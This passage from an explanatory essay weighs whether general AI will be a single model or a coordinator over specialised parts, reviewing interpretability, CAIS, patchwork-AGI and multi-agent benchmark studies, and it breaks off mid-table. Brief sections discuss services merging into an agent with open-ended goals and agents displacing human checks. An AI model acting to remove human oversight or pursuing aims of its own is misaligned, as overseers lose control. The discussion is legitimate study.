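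They then tested whether the neurons for one task mattered for another. For example, they could take the neurons that help a model choose between "the key is" and "the keys are". They could then give the model "86 + 15", but set those neurons to the values they have for "86 + 16". If arithmetic depends on these neurons, the model should be more likely to give the wrong sum.

| Neurons changed | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of different kinds |
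|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The differences are large, although the one for social reasoning could be due to chance. But the method is much better at finding specialised neurons than shared ones. It scores each neuron by multiplying the change in its activity between the two versions by the effect of that change on the answer. A neuron that is equally active for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" scores zero, even if the model could not read either sum without it.

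The separation also shrinks in relative terms when researchers include more neurons. When Han and colleagues increased the share of neurons they changed in one model from 0.1% to 5%, the drop on tasks of the same kind rose from 18 points to 43, while the drop on tasks of different kinds rose from 2 to 17. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with grammar. Removing the 0.5% of units most important for grammar lowered scores by 5.3 points, compared with 1.0 for random units. At 5%, the drops were 15.2 and 12.7 points. The most specialised units appear to be a small part of the network.

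Even a clear result of this kind doesn't prove that a network has separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 experiment by David Plaut and Tim Shallice, in which damage to a network without separate modules still produced opposite patterns of failure. This could happen if every neuron helped with both grammar and arithmetic, but in proportions that varied gradually from 90:10 to 10:90. Damage at one end of the range would mainly harm grammar, and damage at the other would mainly harm arithmetic, even though no boundary separated the two functions.

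### Parts that many tasks share

Other experiments have found single components that do the same job in very different settings. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used, although the inserted features had to be about six times stronger than normal.

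The researchers also found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in ordinary sums, in a table of astronomical measurements and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model used the same part for arithmetic and academic references, which most people would consider different subjects.

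These are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Work on other models also points to a mixture of shared and separate parts. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing a shared core disrupted every language, while removing the parameters tied to one language did more selective damage. Sharing has limits even within a language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that writing a language in the Latin alphabet instead of its own script activates largely different features.

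Anthropic reports that larger models share more of this machinery between languages. If models became more capable mainly by adding separate specialists, one would expect larger models to share less of it.

### Routing between whole models

Some AI products also have a "router", but it chooses between separate models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the product included a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at length. The router chose between them based on how hard the question was and any instructions from the user, such as "think hard about this".

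| | Router in a mixture of experts | Router in a product |
|---|---|---|
| What it assigns | One token at one layer | A whole request |
| Where it sends the work | Sub-networks that can't answer alone | Complete models that can |
| What happens to the results | The layer adds several together | The user gets one model's answer |
| How the parts learn | Together | Separately, if the developer wishes |

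A product's router usually exists to save money. If a fast answer costs 1 cent and a careful one costs 10 cents, sending 80% of requests to the fast model lowers the average cost from 10 cents to 2.8 cents. However, the router will send some hard questions to the weaker model by mistake.

This is a real division into separate models, since a company can replace one without retraining the other. But both models in ChatGPT were general, and they differed more in speed and thoroughness than in subject. The router also didn't split tasks or combine results, which a full coordinator would do. A product that sent legal questions to a legal model and medical questions to a medical one would be closer to a collection of specialists.

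### Is the claim true of everything?

The specialised neurons do not show that a general AI must be a coordinated set of specialised parts, because nearly every complicated thing has specialised parts. A pocket calculator is a single device, even though it has one circuit for adding and another for the display.

Han and colleagues found nontrivial specialisation, with tasks of the same kind sharing about four times as many top neurons as tasks of different kinds. They suggest that such modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems. If so, it would apply equally to one network trained on everything and to a hundred separate programs under a coordinator, and would give no reason to prefer either design.

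In a stronger version of the claim, each part does a recognisable job and works without most of the others, and a separate component assigns the work. Current models don't fit this description well. Their experts can't work alone, their routers don't plan, and some of their parts serve many subjects. The evidence from inside models therefore supports only the weak version, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't rule out building a future system from separate parts.

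### Evidence that could decide it

A useful experiment would keep only the parts of a model that matter most for a single subject, such as law, and delete the rest. If the model is a collection of specialists, its legal ability should survive almost intact while its other abilities disappear. In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues deleted a quarter of the expert neurons in six models, which kept 91–98% of their performance on average. But they chose which neurons to keep with all the subjects in mind, so their result shows that the models had spare neurons without showing that the subjects are separable.

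Another approach would be to train specialists separately, join them with a coordinator, and compare them with a single network given the same data and computing power. The most revealing tasks would combine subjects, such as a court case that depends on statistics. If the specialists did just as well, sharing a network would have little value, but if the single network did much better, its parts must have gained something from learning together.

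In the transfer experiments described earlier, extra training in maths made a small model worse at science, which suggests that the two subjects share some of the model's parts.

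## Why might an advanced system be a coordinator over specialised parts?

The main reason to expect an advanced system to be a coordinator over specialised parts is that large jobs usually consist of smaller ones that need different knowledge. A hospital can replace heart valves, repair its scanners and pay its staff, although no one who works there can do all three. An AI system might likewise be general even if none of its parts is. The main reason for doubt is that the coordinator has to divide the work and judge the results, and an AI that could do this for any task might itself be general.

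### General capability without a general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He challenged the assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent that keeps improving itself and pursues its own goals, and proposed a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service is a task performed for a client, which can be a person or another program. Translating a letter is a service, and so is recognising pedestrians for the program that steers a car.

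His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As AI improves, people can automate more and more human tasks.
2. Developing AI is itself a set of human tasks, such as designing networks, preparing data and testing the results.
3. People can therefore automate more and more of AI development, and eventually all of it.
4. Automated development is also a service. A client describes a new task, and the service builds a system to do it.
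5. A collection of services that includes this one can keep extending itself to new tasks, so the collection has general capability even if none of its members does.

For example, suppose an olive grower wants a program that spots diseased trees, and none exists. One service works out what she needs and asks about anything unclear. Others collect photographs, train a network on them and test it on new trees, and another checks for mistakes once she starts using it. Together, the services have gained an ability that none of them could have built alone. Some services also build better versions of others, so AI improves without any program rewriting itself.

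The third step is weaker than it looks, because automating each task in AI development separately would still leave the work of connecting them, such as noticing that a test failed because the photographs were bad. Drexler would call this another task to automate, but it may be much harder than the rest.

Drexler also writes that the "C" in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and he counts general-purpose agents among the possible services. This makes it almost true by definition that services can do whatever an AGI could, since he can answer that any services unable to do a task that a general agent could do are not yet comprehensive. It is easier to test his claims that collections of services will reach this range of abilities before any single agent does, and that putting all the abilities into one agent would add little value.

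### Why the parts would be specialised

Drexler's main evidence is the way people organise work. A chemical company needs experts in organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations. These experts can train at the same time because each field depends little on the others. The manager who coordinates them needs only a limited part of what each one knows. Drexler argues that a single AI system doing all this work would have to reproduce these divisions internally, where nobody could see them.

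However, people specialise partly because a human life is short, and a language model can learn from more text than anyone could read. Drexler replies that knowledge and tasks fall into clusters whether a person or a machine is learning them. He also pointed to an early mixture-of-experts network for translation, in which training split the work between sub-networks without anyone specifying how. That example now looks weaker, because the "experts" in such networks are not specialists in the ordinary sense.

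He also suggested how a system might find the right specialist. Neural networks can represent a task as a list of numbers, or vector, so that similar tasks get similar vectors. If every service has a vector too, the system can compare a request **a** with a service **b** using their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of **a** × length of **b**)

In a toy example, the first number represents how much a task involves translation and the second how much it involves law. A request to translate a contract might be (0.8, 0.6). A general translator at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a legal research service at (0, 1) scores 0.6, but a contract translator at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, so the request goes to the contract translator. Real vectors can have thousands of numbers. Drexler imagines services covering the space of tasks like tiles, with larger tiles for broader services and gaps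 where nobody has built a service yet.

This method is good at matching a request to an existing service, but it gives much less guidance on how to divide up a request that no service can handle alone.

### Learning and competence

Drexler thinks the word "intelligence" mixes up a child's ability to learn quickly with an expert's ability to solve hard problems. An expert who could no longer form new memories could still solve them. In people the two abilities usually go together, but engineers routinely separate them. A company can train a model, release a fixed version, collect data from thousands of copies at work, and use that data to train the next version.

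General learning could therefore happen in the development process, while the systems that do the work stay narrow and fixed. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories is evidence that GPT-5 is not an AGI, but it is weaker evidence against a collection in which another service keeps records or retrains the model.

Some learning has to happen on the job, though. A new office assistant needs to learn within days how the office files its invoices, which central training won't have covered. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that picking up new tasks quickly, as people do, doesn't fit naturally into Drexler's model. A system that could do this would not need constant retraining, but it would look much more like an ordinary AGI than a service.

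### What large language models changed

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and he didn't foresee how broad a single language model could become. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. In 2023 he acknowledged that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he pointed out that developers were still adapting general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions, so generality had made specialisation easier.

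*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) compares the cost of training a separate system for each task with the cost of adapting one general model. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a system from scratch for each task. Ten tasks would cost $10 trillion, and companies would automate them one at a time, starting with the most profitable. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion. But all ten cost only $1.009 trillion, so companies would have little reason to stop after the first.

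Barnett still expects some specialisation, because a general model costs more to run. A company that only needs translation can shrink its adapted model until it is just good enough at translating, whereas an AI doing a chief executive's job might need as much breadth as possible. He expects these specialists to be reduced versions of a few general models. They can be as narrow as the services Drexler described, but developers have to build the general models first.

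### The patchwork hypothesis

Drexler mostly describes systems that engineers design. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that general capability might also appear in a network of agents that nobody designed as a whole, which it calls patchwork AGI. Under this hypothesis, the network reaches general capability before any single agent in it does.

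One argument for a coordinator starts from the unevenness of current systems, which can solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones. If two agents fail at different things, each can delegate the tasks it does badly to the other. Agents can differ even when they run on the same model, because developers surround it with different tools and fixed procedures, known as scaffolding. Scaffolding that helps with legal work, for example, may hinder other kinds of work.

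Their example is a financial report:

1. Agent A, the coordinator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the four agents in the example could produce the report alone, but by late 2026 one general model with a search tool and somewhere to run code could do all four jobs. The agents are limited mainly by their access to tools, so the example is better evidence for giving a model more tools than for using several agents. A stronger example would involve skills that one model couldn't easily acquire, such as predicting protein structures.

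Tomašev and colleagues also argue that the most powerful models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and this creates a market for many specialised agents. They are right that businesses choose cheaper models, but a cheap model doesn't have to be specialised. The DeepSeek model that reached the gold-medal standard on olympiad problems for 12 cents was a general one. Cost may therefore lead to a mixture of large and small general models instead of specialised models for fields such as law and accounting.

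Agents also need a way to communicate. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives models a standard way to connect to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, gives agents a standard way to pass work to one another. If 100 agents all had to work together without a standard, they might need 4,950 separate connections, one for each pair, whereas each agent has to support a shared standard only once. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

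How soon a patchwork appears would also depend on how easily businesses can replace human work with agents. The network will have few members and links if replacing people stays expensive, but it could grow quickly if doing so becomes cheap. A better coordinator could then suddenly make the larger network much more capable. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a network with no central coordinator, in which agents buy skills from each other. People could also belong to the network, which would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if they did only narrow jobs while the AI agents set the objectives.

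Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of one model, which makes it easier for them to cooperate. But copies also share weaknesses, so they can't compensate for one another's. If most agents descend from a few general models, as Barnett expects, a network of thousands may be much less varied than its size implies.

### How would anyone recognise it?

A company can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody owns a whole network of agents or decides when it is finished. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that a group of agents regularly completes and no member could complete alone, across enough areas to count as general. They would also track the hardest tasks that groups can manage, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. They accept that there may be no clear moment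 when a network becomes generally intelligent.

The network must be compared with its individual members, because otherwise any network containing one very capable model would pass. An examiner could give the same tasks to the best single agent, with the same tools and budget, and credit the network only for tasks that agent fails. The comparison also makes the hypothesis testable. If one model meets a chosen standard for AGI before any network of lesser agents does, the hypothesis is false for that standard.

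The choice of standard matters more than usual here because a group of specialists could match a well-educated adult on every separate test and still be bad at tasks that require several abilities at once, such as comforting a patient while explaining a statistical risk. A fair examination would have to include such tasks.

### When does a team beat its members?

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a mathematical model of how agents with different skills combine. Their example begins with people. Coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and writers have the reverse. The product needs both, such as software with a manual, so the model measures a firm's competence L by the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

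L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of each has average skills of (5, 5), so its competence is 5, even though nobody in it has become better at anything. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

Output also depends on the size of the firm, m, and on its members' average ability to coordinate, c:

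output per person = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term accounts for the losses from working with more colleagues, and it shrinks as the firm grows if c is below 1. Coders and writers score 0.75 at coordination. The example also includes coordinators, who score 0.97 at coordination but only 1 at coding and writing.

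| Firm | Competence | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Six coders | 1.8 | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5.0 | 13.8 | 82.7 |
| The same six and a coordinator | 4.4 | 13.0 | 91.0 |

The coordinator lowers the firm's average skills and its output per person, but raises total output by 8.3. Someone just as weak at both tasks, but with an ordinary coordination score of 0.75, would raise it by only 2.6, so most of the gain comes from better coordination. A fourth coder would add about 12.3, but the example has no coders to spare.

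### What the formulas assume

Imas and colleagues call their formula for output "ad hoc" and describe their results as scenarios rather than forecasts. Several of their conclusions depend on the formula they chose.

The advantage of mixing coders and writers comes from using the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average, a coder alone would already score 5 and would gain no competence by joining a writer. As with AI test scores, which average is right depends on whether the work needs both skills at once.

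Even with the harmonic mean, a team of specialists isn't always more competent than a generalist. A generalist with skills of (6, 6) has a competence of 6, higher than the mixed team's 5, although she is worse at coding than the coders and at writing than the writers. Copying her adds no new skills, so a firm made of her copies also has a competence of 6. Imas and colleagues use this contrast to explain how a team of different people can outperform an AI that is better than the average person, and why the team stops doing so once the AI is good enough at everything.

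In this example, the most productive firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members, which is 6 when c is 0.75 and 174 when c is 0.99. If c rises above 1, there is no best size, and a larger firm always produces more per person. A single giant firm of AI agents could then supply a large market. The full model replaces the exact formula with broader assumptions, but one of them is still that output eventually grows in proportion to some power of the firm's size. Nobody has shown that real groups of AI agents behave like this, and Imas and colleagues cite evidence that current ones coordinate poorly.

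In the model, coordination is also a separate number that can be high when every other skill is low, so the model can't be used to determine whether a real coordinator could be good at its job without understanding the work.

### Does the coordinator have to be general?

This is probably the most important objection to a general system made only of specialists. Ngo argues that combining services to do new tasks well would require a broad understanding of the world. Spelled out, the argument is:

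1. A general system has to handle tasks that its designers didn't expect.
2. Dividing up such a task requires knowing what its parts are, how they affect each other and whether the results fit together.
3. Being able to do this for any task requires a broad understanding of the world.
4. So the coordinator is itself general.

Suppose a town asks an AI system why its river now floods more often. The cause might be heavier rain, new car parks, a blocked channel or a change in how people report floods. To choose which specialists to use, a coordinator needs information about these possible causes. If the rainfall and drainage specialists give conflicting answers, it also needs some basis for choosing between them.

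One reply is that a coordinator can have breadth without depth. A building contractor knows roughly what electricians and plumbers do, in what order they should work and what a bad job looks like, but can't do all the work to a professional standard. A coordinator could similarly be mediocre at everything and still get excellent results from specialists. This is a good reply, but it implies that one part of the system is broad. The system would then be a moderately capable generalist with expert help, and the claim that no part of it is general would be false.

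Another reply is that the coordinator could itself be a set of narrow services. One might list possible causes, another might estimate costs and a third might check for contradictions. Ngo expected Drexler to answer this way, and thought their real disagreement was over whether such a system could compete with a unified one. Something would still have to coordinate these services, but a simple fixed procedure might be enough, as with the simple agents in Minsky's society of mind, so there need not be an endless series of coordinators. However, nobody has shown that a simple procedure over narrow parts can break down unfamiliar problems well.

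Markets offer a third possibility, since they coordinate millions of people without anyone understanding the whole economy. A business can learn from prices that steel has become scarce and respond without knowing why. But nobody can learn from prices alone how to investigate a flood. Someone has to work that out and then buy the services, and in a human economy that person has general abilities.

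The objection therefore holds against the idea that every part could be narrow, at least until someone builds a counterexample. Specialists may still be needed, because a generalist might understand a problem well enough to delegate it but not well enough to solve it.

### Would a single system do better?

Ngo also doubts that every complex task can be divided. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He can't see how one service could understand an idea and another could write the essay. Handing work from one service to another can also lose information. If each handover preserved 95% of what mattered, ten in a row would preserve about 60%.

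He objects mainly to parts that people design or can understand, but accepts that an AGI might be modular inside. Engineers have often found that a network trained on a whole task works better than a chain of hand-designed stages. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, likewise expected structured collections of services to come first and integrated systems to replace them gradually as computing power and data increased. Drexler replied that a unified agent only looks simpler because its complicated machinery is hidden.

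Ngo adds that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so services that need similar abilities might as well share them in one system. Language models largely work this way, with one trained network handling reading, reasoning and planning for many products. The argument is weaker for tasks that share little, such as forecasting the weather and translating poetry.

The writer Gwern Branwen raises a different challenge in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which compares "tool" AIs, which only give people information, with "agent" AIs, which act for themselves. Gwern gives an economic reason to expect agents to win. If a person's checks take up half the time needed for each financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading unless the person is removed.

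Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so it should be at least as good as a tool if it has enough experience to know when acting helps.

These arguments count against leaving people in charge of the coordination. In a form of chess where people could consult programs, players once did well by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. But according to Gwern, from around 2007 the humans' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. A coordinator that is much weaker than its specialists can worsen the results by overruling them. The arguments don't favour one agent over many, however, because Drexler's services can themselves be agents.

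Gwern's reasoning about tools also applies to specialists. A general agent that can call on any specialist can do everything the specialists can, so it should do worse than them only if it costs more or chooses badly. Such an agent is also a coordinator over specialised parts. The two sides then disagree about how much of the work the central agent does itself.

### Can many services become one agent?

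Drexler argues that a collection of services needn't behave like a single agent with a goal, even if each service has one. A standard puzzle about voting shows why. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C and decide by majority:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | A | B | C |
| Service 2 | B | C | A |
| Service 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three services rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Each service's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no single goal describes the group's choices.

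Ngo doubts this arrangement would last. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The separate services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as increasing the share price. A coordinator with a fixed goal would also remove the circle in the example, because it could choose a plan without holding a vote.

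Drexler shares part of this concern. He writes that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that closely linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to corporations, which can have aims that differ from those of the people in them. Whether the services act as an agent matters a great deal for safety, but less for whether the system is general, because a collection of services could cover the full range of human tasks with or without a goal of its own.

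### How have Drexler's expectations held up?

Drexler's broadest prediction has done well, though his record on the details is more mixed. In *Import AI 441*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) credits him with realising before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services instead of one independent agent. Clark calls this one of Drexler's most useful insights.

| Expectation in 2019 | Position in late 2026 |
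|---|---|
| AI will automate more and more of AI development | Correct: AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research |
| Developers will separate learning from use | Mostly correct: they train models centrally and release fixed versions, though models can also learn within a task |
| Broad ability will come from combining narrow systems | Mostly wrong so far: single models are very broad, and many narrower products are adapted from them |
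| General agents will need conceptual breakthroughs, while services will not | Doubtful: general models came largely from more data, more computing power and gradual improvements in training |
| General agents will add little that services can't provide | Unsettled: companies sell general models as agents, but these mostly carry out tasks that users give them |

In 2019, Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine one system generalising across the whole range of human knowledge. Current models still have gaps, but they cover far more of that range than he expected.

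His more recent writing depends less on narrow components. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", which people can direct through structured workflows. A workflow might use fresh copies of the same general model to draft a bridge design, criticise it and estimate its cost. That would still be a coordinated system, but its parts would have identical abilities and be specialised only by their assigned tasks.

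## Do coordinated systems outperform single general models?

Coordinated systems sometimes outperform single general models, mainly when a task splits into parts that several agents can work on separately. When each step depends on the one before, a team usually does worse than a single agent and costs more to run. Nearly all the teams that researchers have tested are made of general models, often copies of one model with different instructions, so the experiments are much better evidence about coordination than about specialisation.

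### A controlled comparison

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, and later enlarged it to 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, both alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and the system joins their results without comparing them.
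- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work to three agents, checks it and combines it.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also send one another some messages directly.

Every system had the same task instructions, tools and reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. Without equal budgets, a team might outperform a single agent only because it used more tokens. The systems were only loosely matched, though, since the centralised team took about 28 turns per task and the single agent about seven.

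The table shows average success rates across the models.

| Tasks | Single agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Debating teams did slightly better than the single agent at web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). In Minecraft, every kind of team scored more than 20 points below the single agent. Across all tasks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

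The two extreme results reflect how well each task divides into independent parts. For a financial question, one agent can often read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies the firm's operations. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. Although looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could see the inventory, the team of agents gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, then used up its budget on messages.

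### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination helps when a single agent is weak, but that its overhead outweighs its benefits once that agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks on its own. This is plausible, because a stronger agent makes fewer mistakes for others to catch, while the overhead of passing messages between agents stays the same.

The figure of 45% comes from an equation that they fitted to all 260 results. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

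0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when P = 0.040 ÷ 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

Both numbers in the equation are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if 0.236 were exact, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 is uncertain because the 260 results come from only six sets of tasks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for 0.236 rose from 0.004 to 0.105, which is too high to rule out chance. They say the rule still holds after this check, but the result they cite concerns another part of the equation, which shows only that models that do well alone also tend to do well in teams.

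The averages in the table don't follow the rule closely either. The single agent scored well below 45% on command-line tasks, yet adding a coordinator made the results worse. How easily a task can be divided explains the pattern at least as well, a factor Kim and colleagues also emphasise.

Some evidence supports the rule. It correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, although each test used only 20 tasks. Newer models' results on web research also fitted the rule. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%.

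### Testing the rule on customer service

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026), Yang and Shi tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated conversations between customers, played by GPT-5.2, and the support desks of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each team had three copies of one model. One copy planned the work and talked to the customer, another used the company's database, and the third advised on company policy. A team could write up to four times as much as a single agent typically needed.

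The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic checks, and about equally well in the other. Its average score was 28 points lower in the main analysis. In two cases the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but success fell from 32.7% to 19.3% in one and from 34.0% to 12.0% in the other. When Yang and Shi removed the spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

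However, the planning agent in these teams couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, so it often gave orders the database agent couldn't follow. Only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written, and 13% named a tool that didn't exist. After a repair, 72% of record-changing orders went through in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with the repaired team. Their results are strong evidence against this particular team, but weaker evidence against the 45% rule.

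They also describe a statistical trap for anyone testing such a rule. Suppose that teams never help or harm, but every score contains some luck. When a single agent is lucky, its score is too high, so the team's gain over it looks too low. A graph of gains against single-agent scores will then slope downwards, with a slope of

−(1 − λ)

where λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real ability. If λ is 0.8, the slope is −0.2, so a model that scores 50 points higher than another on its own will appear to gain 10 points less from a team. Yang and Shi avoided this by rating each model on its work for the other two companies. With that correction, their data were too noisy to show whether teams help less as models improve.

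### How teams fail

Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, in which teams of language models failed at 41–87% of tasks, depending on the kind of work. The study sorts failures into three groups: poor task specification, agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, and inadequate checking of results. A single agent might have failed at the same tasks, so the failure rates alone don't show that teams are a bad idea.

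Kim and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents. Single agents left out information they already had at a rate of 16–25%. A coordinator that checked its agents' work lowered this rate to 8.3% and also reduced contradictions. But teams introduced some new failures, such as conflicts over who should do what. These were most common in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

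They report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure estimates the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed at about 63% of tasks and single agents at about 53%, so the teams' failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high.

### What do more agents add?

Kim and colleagues also tested teams of up to nine agents on web research. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, results improved up to seven agents and then got worse. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, a team with a coordinator gained little from having more than five agents. The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, because each new agent can exchange messages with all the others. Their formula predicts about 157 turns per task for a team of ten, compared with seven for a single agent.

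Letting one agent think for longer may be a better use of the same computing power than adding more agents. According to Imas and colleagues, Toby Ord and others found in 2026 that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of extending a single agent's reasoning. A team can still be worth using when time is short, because its agents can work in parallel.

OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems. Noam Brown, a researcher there, estimated in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the leading companies, and that the rest came from single agents working well for long periods. Imas and colleagues, who report this, add that agents trained as a team easily slip into working independently instead of dividing the labour. Brown's figure is an informed guess, but he has a close view of the largest experiments.

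### A small coordinator with powerful helpers

The best-known result in favour of coordination comes from *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong. They trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to pass work to other models and tools, and rewarded it for correct answers, low cost, speed and following the user's preferences about which tools to use.

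They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. In the table, "basic tools" include web search and a program for running code. The costs are averages per question over this exam and a second test, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles.

| System | Score on Humanity's Last Exam | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with basic tools | 4.7% | 1.3 cents |
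| Small model that can also call other models | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
| The same, after training as a coordinator | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 that can also call other models | 21.2% | 17.8 cents |

The trained coordinator beat GPT-5 by two points at less than a third of the cost. But it could call GPT-5, and most of its improvement came from access to other models. The untrained small model gained 26 points when it could call them, and it called GPT-5 about six times per task on average across the tests. Training it to coordinate added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds.

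The coordinator also had access to specialised models for coding and mathematics, but rarely used them. Of the 4.9 calls it made to other models per task, 3.3 went to GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini, 1.3 to another general model, and only 0.3 to the specialists. This may partly reflect the tests, since neither the Wikipedia questions nor a third test, on customer service, needed much advanced mathematics.

Su and colleagues then replaced the helpers with a set that didn't include GPT-5, and the coordinator's score fell to 22.0%. Claude Opus 4.1, probably the strongest model in the new set, scored 19.8% with basic tools. In both cases, the coordinator scored about two points higher than its best helper alone, at less than half the cost. The quality of its answers still depended mainly on the strongest general model available.

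GPT-5 was a poor coordinator. Its score dropped by 14 points when it could call other models, because it passed too much of the work to GPT-5 mini. Coordinating therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, as Imas and colleagues assume in their theory of firms. Kim and colleagues found a hint of this when they combined stronger and weaker models from the same company. In all three companies' model families, a weaker coordinator with stronger workers beat the reverse arrangement, though only by 2 to 5 points.

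These results support the idea that a coordinator can have broad knowledge without deep expertise. The small model got good answers to questions it couldn't answer alone, but it was still a language model with some knowledge of many subjects.

### Folding a team into one agent

If all the agents in a team are copies of one model, a single copy may be able to play every role. Li (2026) tested this in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* by turning each agent's instructions into a "skill" that one agent can use when needed. For example, a team for school maths problems had one agent to break the problem into steps, another to solve it and a third to check the answer. Li replaced them with one agent that did all three jobs in a single response.

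| Task | Team | One agent with skills | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
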